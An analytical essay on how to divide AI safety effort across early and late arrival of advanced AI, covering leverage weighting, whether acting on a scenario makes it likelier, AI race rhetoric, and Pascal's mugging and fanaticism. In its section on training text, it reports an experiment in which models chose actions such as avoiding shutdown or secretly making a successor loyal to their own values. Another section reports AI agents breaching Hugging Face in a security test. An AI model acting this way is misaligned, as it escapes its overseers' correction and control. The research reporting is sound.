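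Much of the dispute comes from different forecasts. Suppose doubling the effort does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. The best share of effort for early AI is then 43% using Ord's probability of 20%, and 75% using Greenblatt's 50%, though their milestones differ somewhat. A field with 75% of its people on early AI would have too many there by Ord's forecast but the right share by Greenblatt's. Anyone who accepts the November forecasts should move further towards early AI than Ord's March essay suggests.

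Nobody has published a measurement of how the field's effort divides between early and late AI. Delaney wrote in 2026 only that such an analysis "could be interesting". It would be hard, because the date when a person expects AI may not match the date their work suits. For example, a researcher who expects AI in 2028 might propose an international agency that would take ten years to set up.

Coefficient Giving's figures show where some of the money goes, but they don't divide it by when transformative AI is expected to arrive. Last year it set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across arrival dates. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes a long time. *Claire Zabel*, a staff profile on Coefficient Giving's website, says the new team's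 leader ran the funder's field-building programme from 2018 to 2024. The funder has moved an experienced manager from slow work to urgent work, but this is weak evidence about the overall balance.

Other changes are equally hard to classify. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, explains that as their timelines shortened, they shifted towards creating projects for which they had received no good applications. This takes much more staff time per dollar, so they closed an open call for proposals, though they would have preferred to do both. Planning for early AI clearly took staff time from other work here, but the applicants who lost a source of money may not have been working on late AI.

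Better information exists on how technical research divides by alignment difficulty. Arb Research labels research agendas by the level of difficulty they aim to help with. Of the 62 labeled agendas, 25 aim at average difficulty, 19 at pessimistic cases and 18 at the worst case. These counts are fairly even, but the agendas differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, in some sense, work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, which it counts as average-case work. Most of the worst-case theoretical agendas have ten people or fewer. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, relied on public information and left out policy, so their review doesn't measure the whole field.

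### Different dates for different people

Delaney argues that people should specialise in different timelines even if they agree on the probabilities. High-school students, for example, should focus more on later AI than company staff and key officials do. So a field that wants to put 56% of its effort on early AI shouldn't ask each member to spend 56% of their time on it.

Suppose an employee of an AI company could do 6 units of good if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. A student could do 0.2 units if it comes early and 2 if it comes late. Both think there is a 30% chance that AI comes early.

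| | Expected good from a year spent on early AI | Expected good from a year spent on late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Student | 0.06 | 1.4 |

If both split their time 56 to 44, they do about 2.0 units of good between them. If the employee works only on early AI and the student only on late AI, they do 3.2 units, or about 60% more, without either having to change a belief.

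The date to plan for depends on the kind of work as well as the job. Delaney thinks policy work inside AI companies can produce results very soon, while American government policy matters at almost any date. Policy in China and in middle powers (countries with some influence, but less than the United States or China) matters more if AI takes longer. An official in a middle power may therefore have good reason to plan for a later date than an equally senior official in Washington.

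Greenblatt's advice leaves room for some people to prepare for later AI. He says most people should focus on early AI, but adds that he may mean most of the field's labour, weighted by the quality of each person's work. A few experienced researchers could account for much of that total, so many beginners could train for later dates while most of the weighted labour stayed on early AI.

People can specialise well only if they know what others are doing. A commenter on Delaney's post suggested a table with specific projects as rows, ranges of dates as columns and a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Projects that rate highly at every date would suit people who are very unsure when AI will arrive. If funders added how many people and how much money each project has, someone choosing a career could also see which useful work almost nobody is doing.

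## Can acting on a scenario make it more likely?

A planner who multiplies probability by leverage assumes that the work won't change which scenario happens. For most people this is close enough to the truth. A team that writes emergency plans for AI companies has hardly any effect on when AI systems take over AI research. But a company that trains the most capable models, or a government that funds a crash programme, can bring that date closer.

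### The missing term

Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. The chance of a good outcome is 40% if it arrives early and 80% if it arrives late, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%. A project that raises the early figure from 40% to 45% increases the overall chance by 1 percentage point, to 73%.

If the project also makes early arrival more likely, some futures that had an 80% chance of going well now have only a 45% chance. The full gain is

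gain = pΔa + (1 − p)Δb + Δp(a′ − b′)

Here p is the probability of early arrival, and a and b are the chances of a good outcome if AI comes early or late. Δ is the change the project causes, and a′ and b′ are the chances after that change. The first two terms are the usual ones, probability times leverage. The third is the change in the scenario's probability times how much better or worse it is than the alternative. Even after the project improves the early scenario, the chance of a good outcome is 35 points lower there than in the late one, so each point the project adds to the probability of early arrival lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.35 points. The project does net harm if it raises the probability of early arrival by more than about 2.9 points.

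| Rise in the probability of early arrival | Gain from the better early outcome | Loss from the shift | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 1 point | 1.0 | 0.35 | +0.65 |
| 2.9 points | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0 |
| 5 points | 1.0 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 10 points | 1.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 |

The break-even point depends on how likely the planner thinks early arrival is. Someone who gives it a 60% chance will value the same project at 3 points, and will think it worthwhile unless it raises that chance by at least 8.6 points. If a year of planning for early AI has raised that person's estimate from 20% without new evidence, they will also worry too little about hastening it.

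The third term can also be a benefit. A warning that cut the probability of early arrival from 20% to 17% would add 1.2 points, slightly more than the project would, without improving the outcome in either scenario.

### Building it because it is coming anyway

Some people who expect advanced AI soon conclude that they should build it carefully themselves or fund someone who will. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer slower progress, but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". This reasoning comes close to assuming that Anthropic's own work doesn't make fast progress more likely (Δp = 0).

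Anthropic worked at the frontier mainly to do research. It thought many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, it expected to need large models to prove that. It also tried to limit how much it sped up the field. It generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research before releasing anything to the public.

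Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how one careful company could make the others safer. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this influence works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

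That admission implies that a leading company affects both parts of the formula. It raises the chance of a good outcome if AI comes early, but it also makes early AI more likely. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but we can't compare that record with what would have happened if the company hadn't existed.

A rough bound on the acceleration is possible. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, removing the leader would directly delay the frontier by a few months at most. Suppose "early" means 2027, "late" means 2035, and the chance of a good outcome rises steadily from 40% to 80% between them, or 5 points a year. Bringing AI forward by three months then lowers that chance by 1.25 points, and the company has to raise it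 by more than that in other ways to do more good than harm. The reduction could be much larger if the company's success drew years of extra investment into the field, or smaller if its researchers would have done the same work for a rival.

Critics mostly attack Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and points out that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. Motives alone don't determine whether a company does more good than harm, but they are a reason to distrust Anthropic's own estimates, since it profits from believing that its safety work matters a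 great deal and its acceleration of AI very little.

The argument also gets weaker each time someone uses it. Suppose three careful companies enter one after another, and each makes early arrival 2 percentage points more likely. If AI does arrive early, the first company raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 points, the second by 2 and the third by 1, because the later companies mostly repeat the first one's safety work. The overall chance of a good outcome rises from 72% to 72.3% with the first company, then falls to 72.1% with the second and 71.7% with the third. Each company can truthfully say that AI is coming anyway, but this is partly because of the other two.

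There is some historical evidence that acting on a scenario can make it more likely. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence that such companies speed up the field is fairly good, since even Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepts that they do. The evidence is poor on how much they speed it up and whether their safety work makes up for it.

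### Talk of a race

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing to build superintelligence, and estimates that a crash programme would do ten times as much good in that scenario as otherwise. That scenario therefore gets 71% of the decision weight, and the programme goes ahead. Chinese officials notice and start their own. The American official now sees strong evidence of a Chinese race, and may never learn that the American programme caused it.

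In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambitions. But they thought the talk could be dangerous, as well as the race itself, because developers who believe they are racing may cut corners on safety and rival states may drift towards conflict. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

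Race talk can therefore do harm in two ways, by making early AI more likely and by making it go worse. If it raised the probability of early arrival by 5 points and lowered the chance of a good outcome in that case from 40% to 35%, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall from 72% to 68.75%.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why an AI race could be hard to stop. Each side may fear that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so the two sides can disagree about who is ahead. They might also automate military decisions to save time. Even the winner could lose control of the superintelligence it built.

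American politicians have used the idea. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer reports that opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

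China's own plans look different. Its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of its national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project on that scale would require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals.

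In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China didn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This supports the critics' claim that the race story is inaccurate, but weakens their claim that it is self-fulfilling. By then, Americans had been warning of a Chinese race for about nine years without causing one. The effect may be slow, and one person's remark about the mood in 2025 hints at it. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that year said that Washington's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

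The effect on American policy is better documented, though not all of it would bring AI sooner. The Biden administration used the race to justify restricting China's access to advanced chips, which should slow Chinese progress. The Trump administration used it to justify removing rules at home. American companies also have strong commercial reasons to compete with one another, so it is hard to tell how much slower they would have moved without talk of a race with China.

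### Scenarios that people read

Detailed scenarios reach some of the people who will decide whether they come true. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks and that the team gave a talk at OpenAI. Axios reports in *First look* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

Readers can respond to the same scenario in opposite ways. An official who reads about companies losing control of AI in 2027 may want to slow them down, while an executive may treat the dates as targets and an investor may use the scenario to decide what to buy. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly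 manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Buying these companies' existing shares can make it cheaper for them to raise money for data centres, even though the purchase itself doesn't fund construction.

A warning may have helped create a major AI developer. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself and control as much of it as he could. Goertzel has worked on AGI for decades, but he is a hostile critic of such warnings, and his account is a single sentence. Musk also had other reasons to be interested in AI.

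Predictions of certain disaster could also do harm by persuading people that effort is pointless. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. In the formula, giving up lowers the chance of a good outcome in every scenario where effort would have helped, whether or not it changes the date.

None of this shows that a published scenario has changed when advanced AI will arrive. Many influential people have read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't mean they acted on it. The vice president had read it, but the White House still pushed back in September 2026 when Amodei called for slower development. Nobody knows how the companies would have behaved if the scenario had never been published.

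The AI Futures Project has since tried to use this effect deliberately. Its 2026 scenario describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies disclose more and spreading power among more companies and countries. *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, calls the scenario a proposal but says it may be better to start with domestic rules than with the international agreement that comes first in the scenario. A planner shouldn't treat such a scenario as a forecast, because it was written partly to make the events it describes more likely.

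### Text that AI systems learn from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from text that includes research papers, news and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on many such accounts might behave like the AI systems in them. This would make scenarios with misaligned AI more likely, regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, along with stories about evil machines and other hostile non-human minds. They gave the last two ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one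 version's documents and well in the other's.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid being shut down. In one scenario, adapted from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is told to design its successor and has a way to make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

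| Training text | Bad choices, questions covered by the documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the bad stories had a small effect that didn't carry over. The second row is the clearest sign that ordinary writing about AI does harm. But the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as warnings, so we can't tell from the improvement how much harm the warnings did.

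Developers normally follow pretraining with a second stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. After the researchers put all four models through this stage, the one trained on bad stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. The good stories still helped. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, when the team added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after the second stage.

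This is a controlled experiment, so it is the best causal evidence for any of the four routes. But the models it tested are very different from the ones people fear. They were much smaller than today's leading models and could only choose between two written answers. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so a difference as small as the one between 45% and 51% might partly be chance. The training also didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on.

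The results are mildly reassuring for people who write about AI risk. The invented bad stories came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or fragments of words, equal to 80,000 scenarios of 50,000 words each. One more report about misaligned AI is unlikely to matter much by comparison. Developers can also counteract such text by adding the good stories, which worked well even in the last 1% of pretraining and lowered scores on ordinary ability tests by only 2 to 4 points on average. Many of these stories describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so a writer can help without avoiding the subject of misalignment.

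### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A warning can also lead people to prevent the scenario it describes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for slower development, and one of them compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

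Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. In his September essay, he writes that he changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Delay would gain nothing if nobody used the time well, because late AI would then be no safer than early AI.

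On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are so close behind.

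The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the team thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. In the earlier illustration, where each year of delay adds 5 points to the chance of a good outcome, 2 to 3 days would add 0.03 to 0.04 points.

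| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| The same wait, but 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures in the table are also medians from the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei recommends making the longer one a legal requirement. These waits have a larger effect than the six-week delay because they apply to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. The estimates assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the estimates are.

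It is less clear that warnings caused the delay. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted it and that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard. In his September essay, he attributes his change of mind to an actual attack and a visible acceleration, which is better evidence that events change companies' behaviour than that scenarios do. Years of written warnings may have helped people see what the attack could mean, but this is hard to test. At least the path from the attack to Amodei's change of mind, and from there to the delay, is short and documented. The other routes to an earlier or later arrival have no evidence as direct.

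The delay could do more good if it changes what other companies do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that some earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Without it, a rival may treat a careful company's pause as a chance to catch up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. Talk of a race is most dangerous if this is right, because it could make that agreement harder to reach.

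## When does this reasoning become a bet on tiny probabilities?

A company that postpones its next model can delay dangerous AI by days or weeks. One researcher or donor usually has a much smaller effect, and may seem to be giving up good they would be sure to do for a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. Whether this objection holds depends on which probability is negligible.

### Three different probabilities

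Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems take over AI research soon. If they do, a large programme of emergency planning has a 5% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. The programme needs 10,000 people, and each supplies an equal share of its effect. The chance that one particular member prevents the disaster is then

20% × 5% × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

The 20% is the credence in the scenario, the 5% is the chance that the plan works if the scenario holds, and the one in a million is the chance that one person's effort makes the difference. Someone who dismisses early AI as a one-in-a-million possibility has confused the scenario's probability with one person's chance of making the difference, and so has a member of the programme who claims a 20% chance of saving the world.

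A one-in-a-million chance of making the difference can still be worth a lot. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion or so people now alive, each member saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that a charity distributing malaria nets prevented one young child's death for every $3,710. At that price, $100,000 would save about 27 children. If a member's work also costs $100,000, the nets would save more lives in expectation only when the member's chance of making the difference is below about 1 in 300 million.

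### Pascal's mugging

The same multiplication can lead to absurd results. In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with more money. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the 10 livres in the wallet. Pascal reasonably replies that this bigger promise is much less believable, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

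The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet as much as one happy day of life, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

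Pascal's mistake was to agree to one probability for every promise the mugger might make, which let the mugger name whatever stakes he needed. If Pascal had been a million times more sceptical, the mugger would only have had to promise a million times as many days. Pascal would have been safe only if his probability had kept falling as fast as the promises grew.

Some philosophers reply that Pascal has no reason to single out this possibility. Another stranger might, with an equally tiny probability, reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, and the two possibilities would cancel out. This works if the two are equally likely. But the mugger has made a claim, and with stakes this large, even slight evidence in his favour could give handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

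*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the problem arises even without magic. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the extremely small chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Can leverage weighting be mugged?

A planner who measures leverage only by cuts in risk is well protected against betting on tiny probabilities. No project can cut a risk by more than 100 percentage points, so a scenario with a probability of one in a billion can add at most 0.0000001 points to the expected benefit, compared with 1.4 points for the emergency team in the first worked example.

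The protection disappears if the planner also multiplies by the number of lives at stake. Suppose the team would cut the risk by 1 point in a one-in-a-billion scenario where a trillion times as many lives depend on the result. On the same scale, that reduction is worth 1,000 points, so the scenario gets 99.9% of the decision weight, and someone could redirect the whole plan by describing a large enough future.

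Taylor and MacAskill's scale avoids this by giving the best achievable future a value of 1, so no scenario can have a higher value. But capping value also has drawbacks.

### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and keeps making offers on the same terms. Each trade looks well worth taking because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the risk. After about 700 trades, the ticket has an even chance of working. After 50,000, it offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

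Beckstead and Thomas call a person who accepts every trade reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical. For a large enough prize, such a person would exchange any certain good for any chance of winning, however small. A person who stops somewhere is timid, because at that point no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny loss of probability. Avoiding both requires denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

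Timidity leads to strange choices, though it may sound like common sense. Suppose the value of extra life has an upper limit, and ten billion happy years come very close to it. One coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who accepts timidity should prefer the first toss, because the extra years are worth less to them than avoiding one more second of misery.

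A limit on the total value of the world also makes today's choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. If enough good things happened in other galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would then hardly count as an improvement.

Recklessness has equally serious problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Every possible prize is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A reckless player would therefore trade any prize they won for a new ticket, which means they value the gamble more than any of its possible prizes. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good.

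### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts that last conclusion. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. He finds choosing the research counterintuitive, but thinks every alternative is worse.

He gives little weight to the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, participants wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that the intuition is more than a first reaction, and that his own conviction grows the more he reflects on it.

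Wilkinson's main arguments therefore start from principles that seem harder to reject. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introduction to the subject, gives a simple version of one of them. Suppose a safe option creates one happy life, while a risky option has a 10% chance of creating 19 and otherwise creates none. A distant planet that nobody can affect has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and a 5% chance of each number from 1 to 18. The risky option pays off exactly when the planet has no happy lives. The table gives the chance of each total number of happy lives across both places.

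| Total number of happy lives | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Each number from 2 to 18 | 5% | 5% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |

The risky option differs only in moving 5 percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is clearly better overall. If uncertainty about a planet beyond anyone's influence shouldn't affect choices on Earth, the risky option must also be better when considered alone. This argument leads to fanaticism, because it still works if the 10% becomes one in a million, or any smaller number, as long as the prize is large enough.

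Wilkinson also gives an example involving the ancient Indus Valley. A donor who rejects fanaticism may have to take the risky option today if they are unsure in a particular way about how good life was there. Yet they know that if they studied the civilisation for years and settled the question, they would switch to the safe option, whatever they had learned.

These arguments are strong but not conclusive. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that two of the principles, in their most general form, contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. At least one must fail somewhere, so people who reject fanaticism can reasonably ask why it shouldn't fail here.

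### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because otherwise they will accept bets that almost certainly leave them poor and close to death. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli made much the same proposal in 1714.

Part of Monton's case is that people live only once. The usual defence of expected value is that results average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to average out. Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive for choices about one's own life, but less so for moral choices, because many people make moral choices and the good that results adds up. Wilkinson's reply works well for moderately small chances. If a million people each take an independent one-in-a-million bet,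 there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But if everyone on Earth took a separate bet with odds of 1 in 10^20, the chance that any of them would succeed would still be less than one in ten billion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, in which case some of them would win even those bets.

The most serious difficulty for Monton's rule is that any outcome becomes improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. A person who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Barrington makes the same objection in *Deontological decision theory* (2022), and adds that a person who ignores an improbable state can't distinguish a small risk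 from a much smaller one.

Dividing up actions causes a similar problem. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of very roughly 8 in a million. A pedestrian who ignored risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and over 50 years of daily crossings the risk would add up to about 14%. One solution is to judge the habit instead of each crossing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this reasoning to seatbelts, which a driver wears on every journey because the lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. This approach requires a rule for deciding which risks to count together.

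Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version of Monton's rule. It gives almost no weight to the best and worst ends of the range of results, rather than dropping particular outcomes. This solves the problem of the ten happy years, but a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives still counts for less than a chance just above it of creating one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

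All of these positions have serious problems. But a planner doesn't need to settle the dispute if the probabilities in the plan are well above any sensible threshold.

### The leverage penalty

Another response is to keep multiplying the probability by the stakes, but to assign a lower probability. In his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky discussed an idea he credited to the economist Robin Hanson. If some people each have sole power over the lives of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position. So before looking at any evidence, a person should put the probability of being one of them at no more than roughly 1/N. A mugger who threatens a thousand times as many people becomes a thousand times less believable, so the larger threat doesn't increase the expected harm.

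The penalty fits Yudkowsky's version of the mugging, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. It fits Bostrom's version less well, because Pascal himself would enjoy all the extra days of life. To apply it there, Pascal would have to count days instead of people and ask how likely it is that today is the one day that determines quadrillions of others.

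Yudkowsky saw that the penalty can rule out claims that the evidence has made quite believable, a problem that Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* also notes. Suppose the mugger says that 10^80 lives are at stake and then performs an obvious miracle. To reach even odds, Pascal needs evidence that favours the mugger by 10^80 to 1. Nothing he sees can be that strong, because the chance that he is hallucinating is far greater than 1 in 10^80, so he would have to go on disbelieving the mugger.

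For ordinary numbers of people, evidence can easily overcome the penalty. Suppose one person's work will decide whether all 8 billion people survive. A randomly chosen person has a 1 in 8 billion chance of being that person. If the decisive person is certainly among the 100,000 people closest to advanced AI, anyone who learns they are in that group should raise their estimate to 1 in 100,000. The emergency planner's one in a million is ten times smaller, so this kind of evidence can easily support it.

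If N includes everyone who might ever live, the penalty becomes far harsher. Yudkowsky doesn't base the case for AI work on tiny chances of affecting that many people. He has argued that if a project has only a tiny chance of changing the world's fate, people should look for one with a better chance.

### Are we at the most influential time?

MacAskill made a related argument in his 2019 essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If humanity could last for a million centuries, a person who knew nothing else should give this century a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential. To raise that to 10%, they would need evidence that favours the claim by about 110,000 to 1. MacAskill doubted that the arguments for our special influence were that strong, and thought it might be better to save money for later generations who would know more.

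In the discussion that followed, Ord objected to giving every century the same starting probability. Early generations can affect everything after them, and a species can destroy itself only once, so the most influential time is more likely to come early. For example, a planner could make each century's probability inversely proportional to its place in the sequence. Our species is roughly 2,000 centuries old, so this century's chance of being the most influential would be about 1 in 29,000, and evidence of 3,200 to 1 would raise it to 10%. Others cited such evidence, noting that humanity still lives on one planet and has only recently gained the power to destroy itself. Few centuries in a very long history could fit that description.

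The choice of starting probability matters a lot here, and nobody has a decisive argument for one over another. But leverage weighting relies on a much weaker claim than the one MacAskill was questioning. The emergency planner only has to believe that the work does more good if AI comes soon than if it comes later, which could be true even if the most influential century is thousands of years away. MacAskill's argument bears more directly on whether a donor should spend money now or invest it for the distant future.

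### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Millions of people act on a tiny chance of making a difference when they vote. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

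A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, and every margin from a 10-point win for one candidate to a 10-point win for the other is equally likely. That range covers about a million votes, so the chance of an exact tie is about one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the state would then decide the national result, one voter has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive.

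If the better candidate was worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote in one of those four states had an expected value of $3,000 to the country, compared with $500 for the average vote. Few people would call such a voter a victim of Pascal's mugging, which is why the EA Forum entry compares long-shot causes to voting.

The comparison supports the emergency planner's case, since the planner is ten times as likely to make a difference as a voter in Colorado. But voting takes perhaps an hour, while the planner may give up a year. Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a tie from polls and past elections, whereas the 5% chance that the emergency programme works is a guess.

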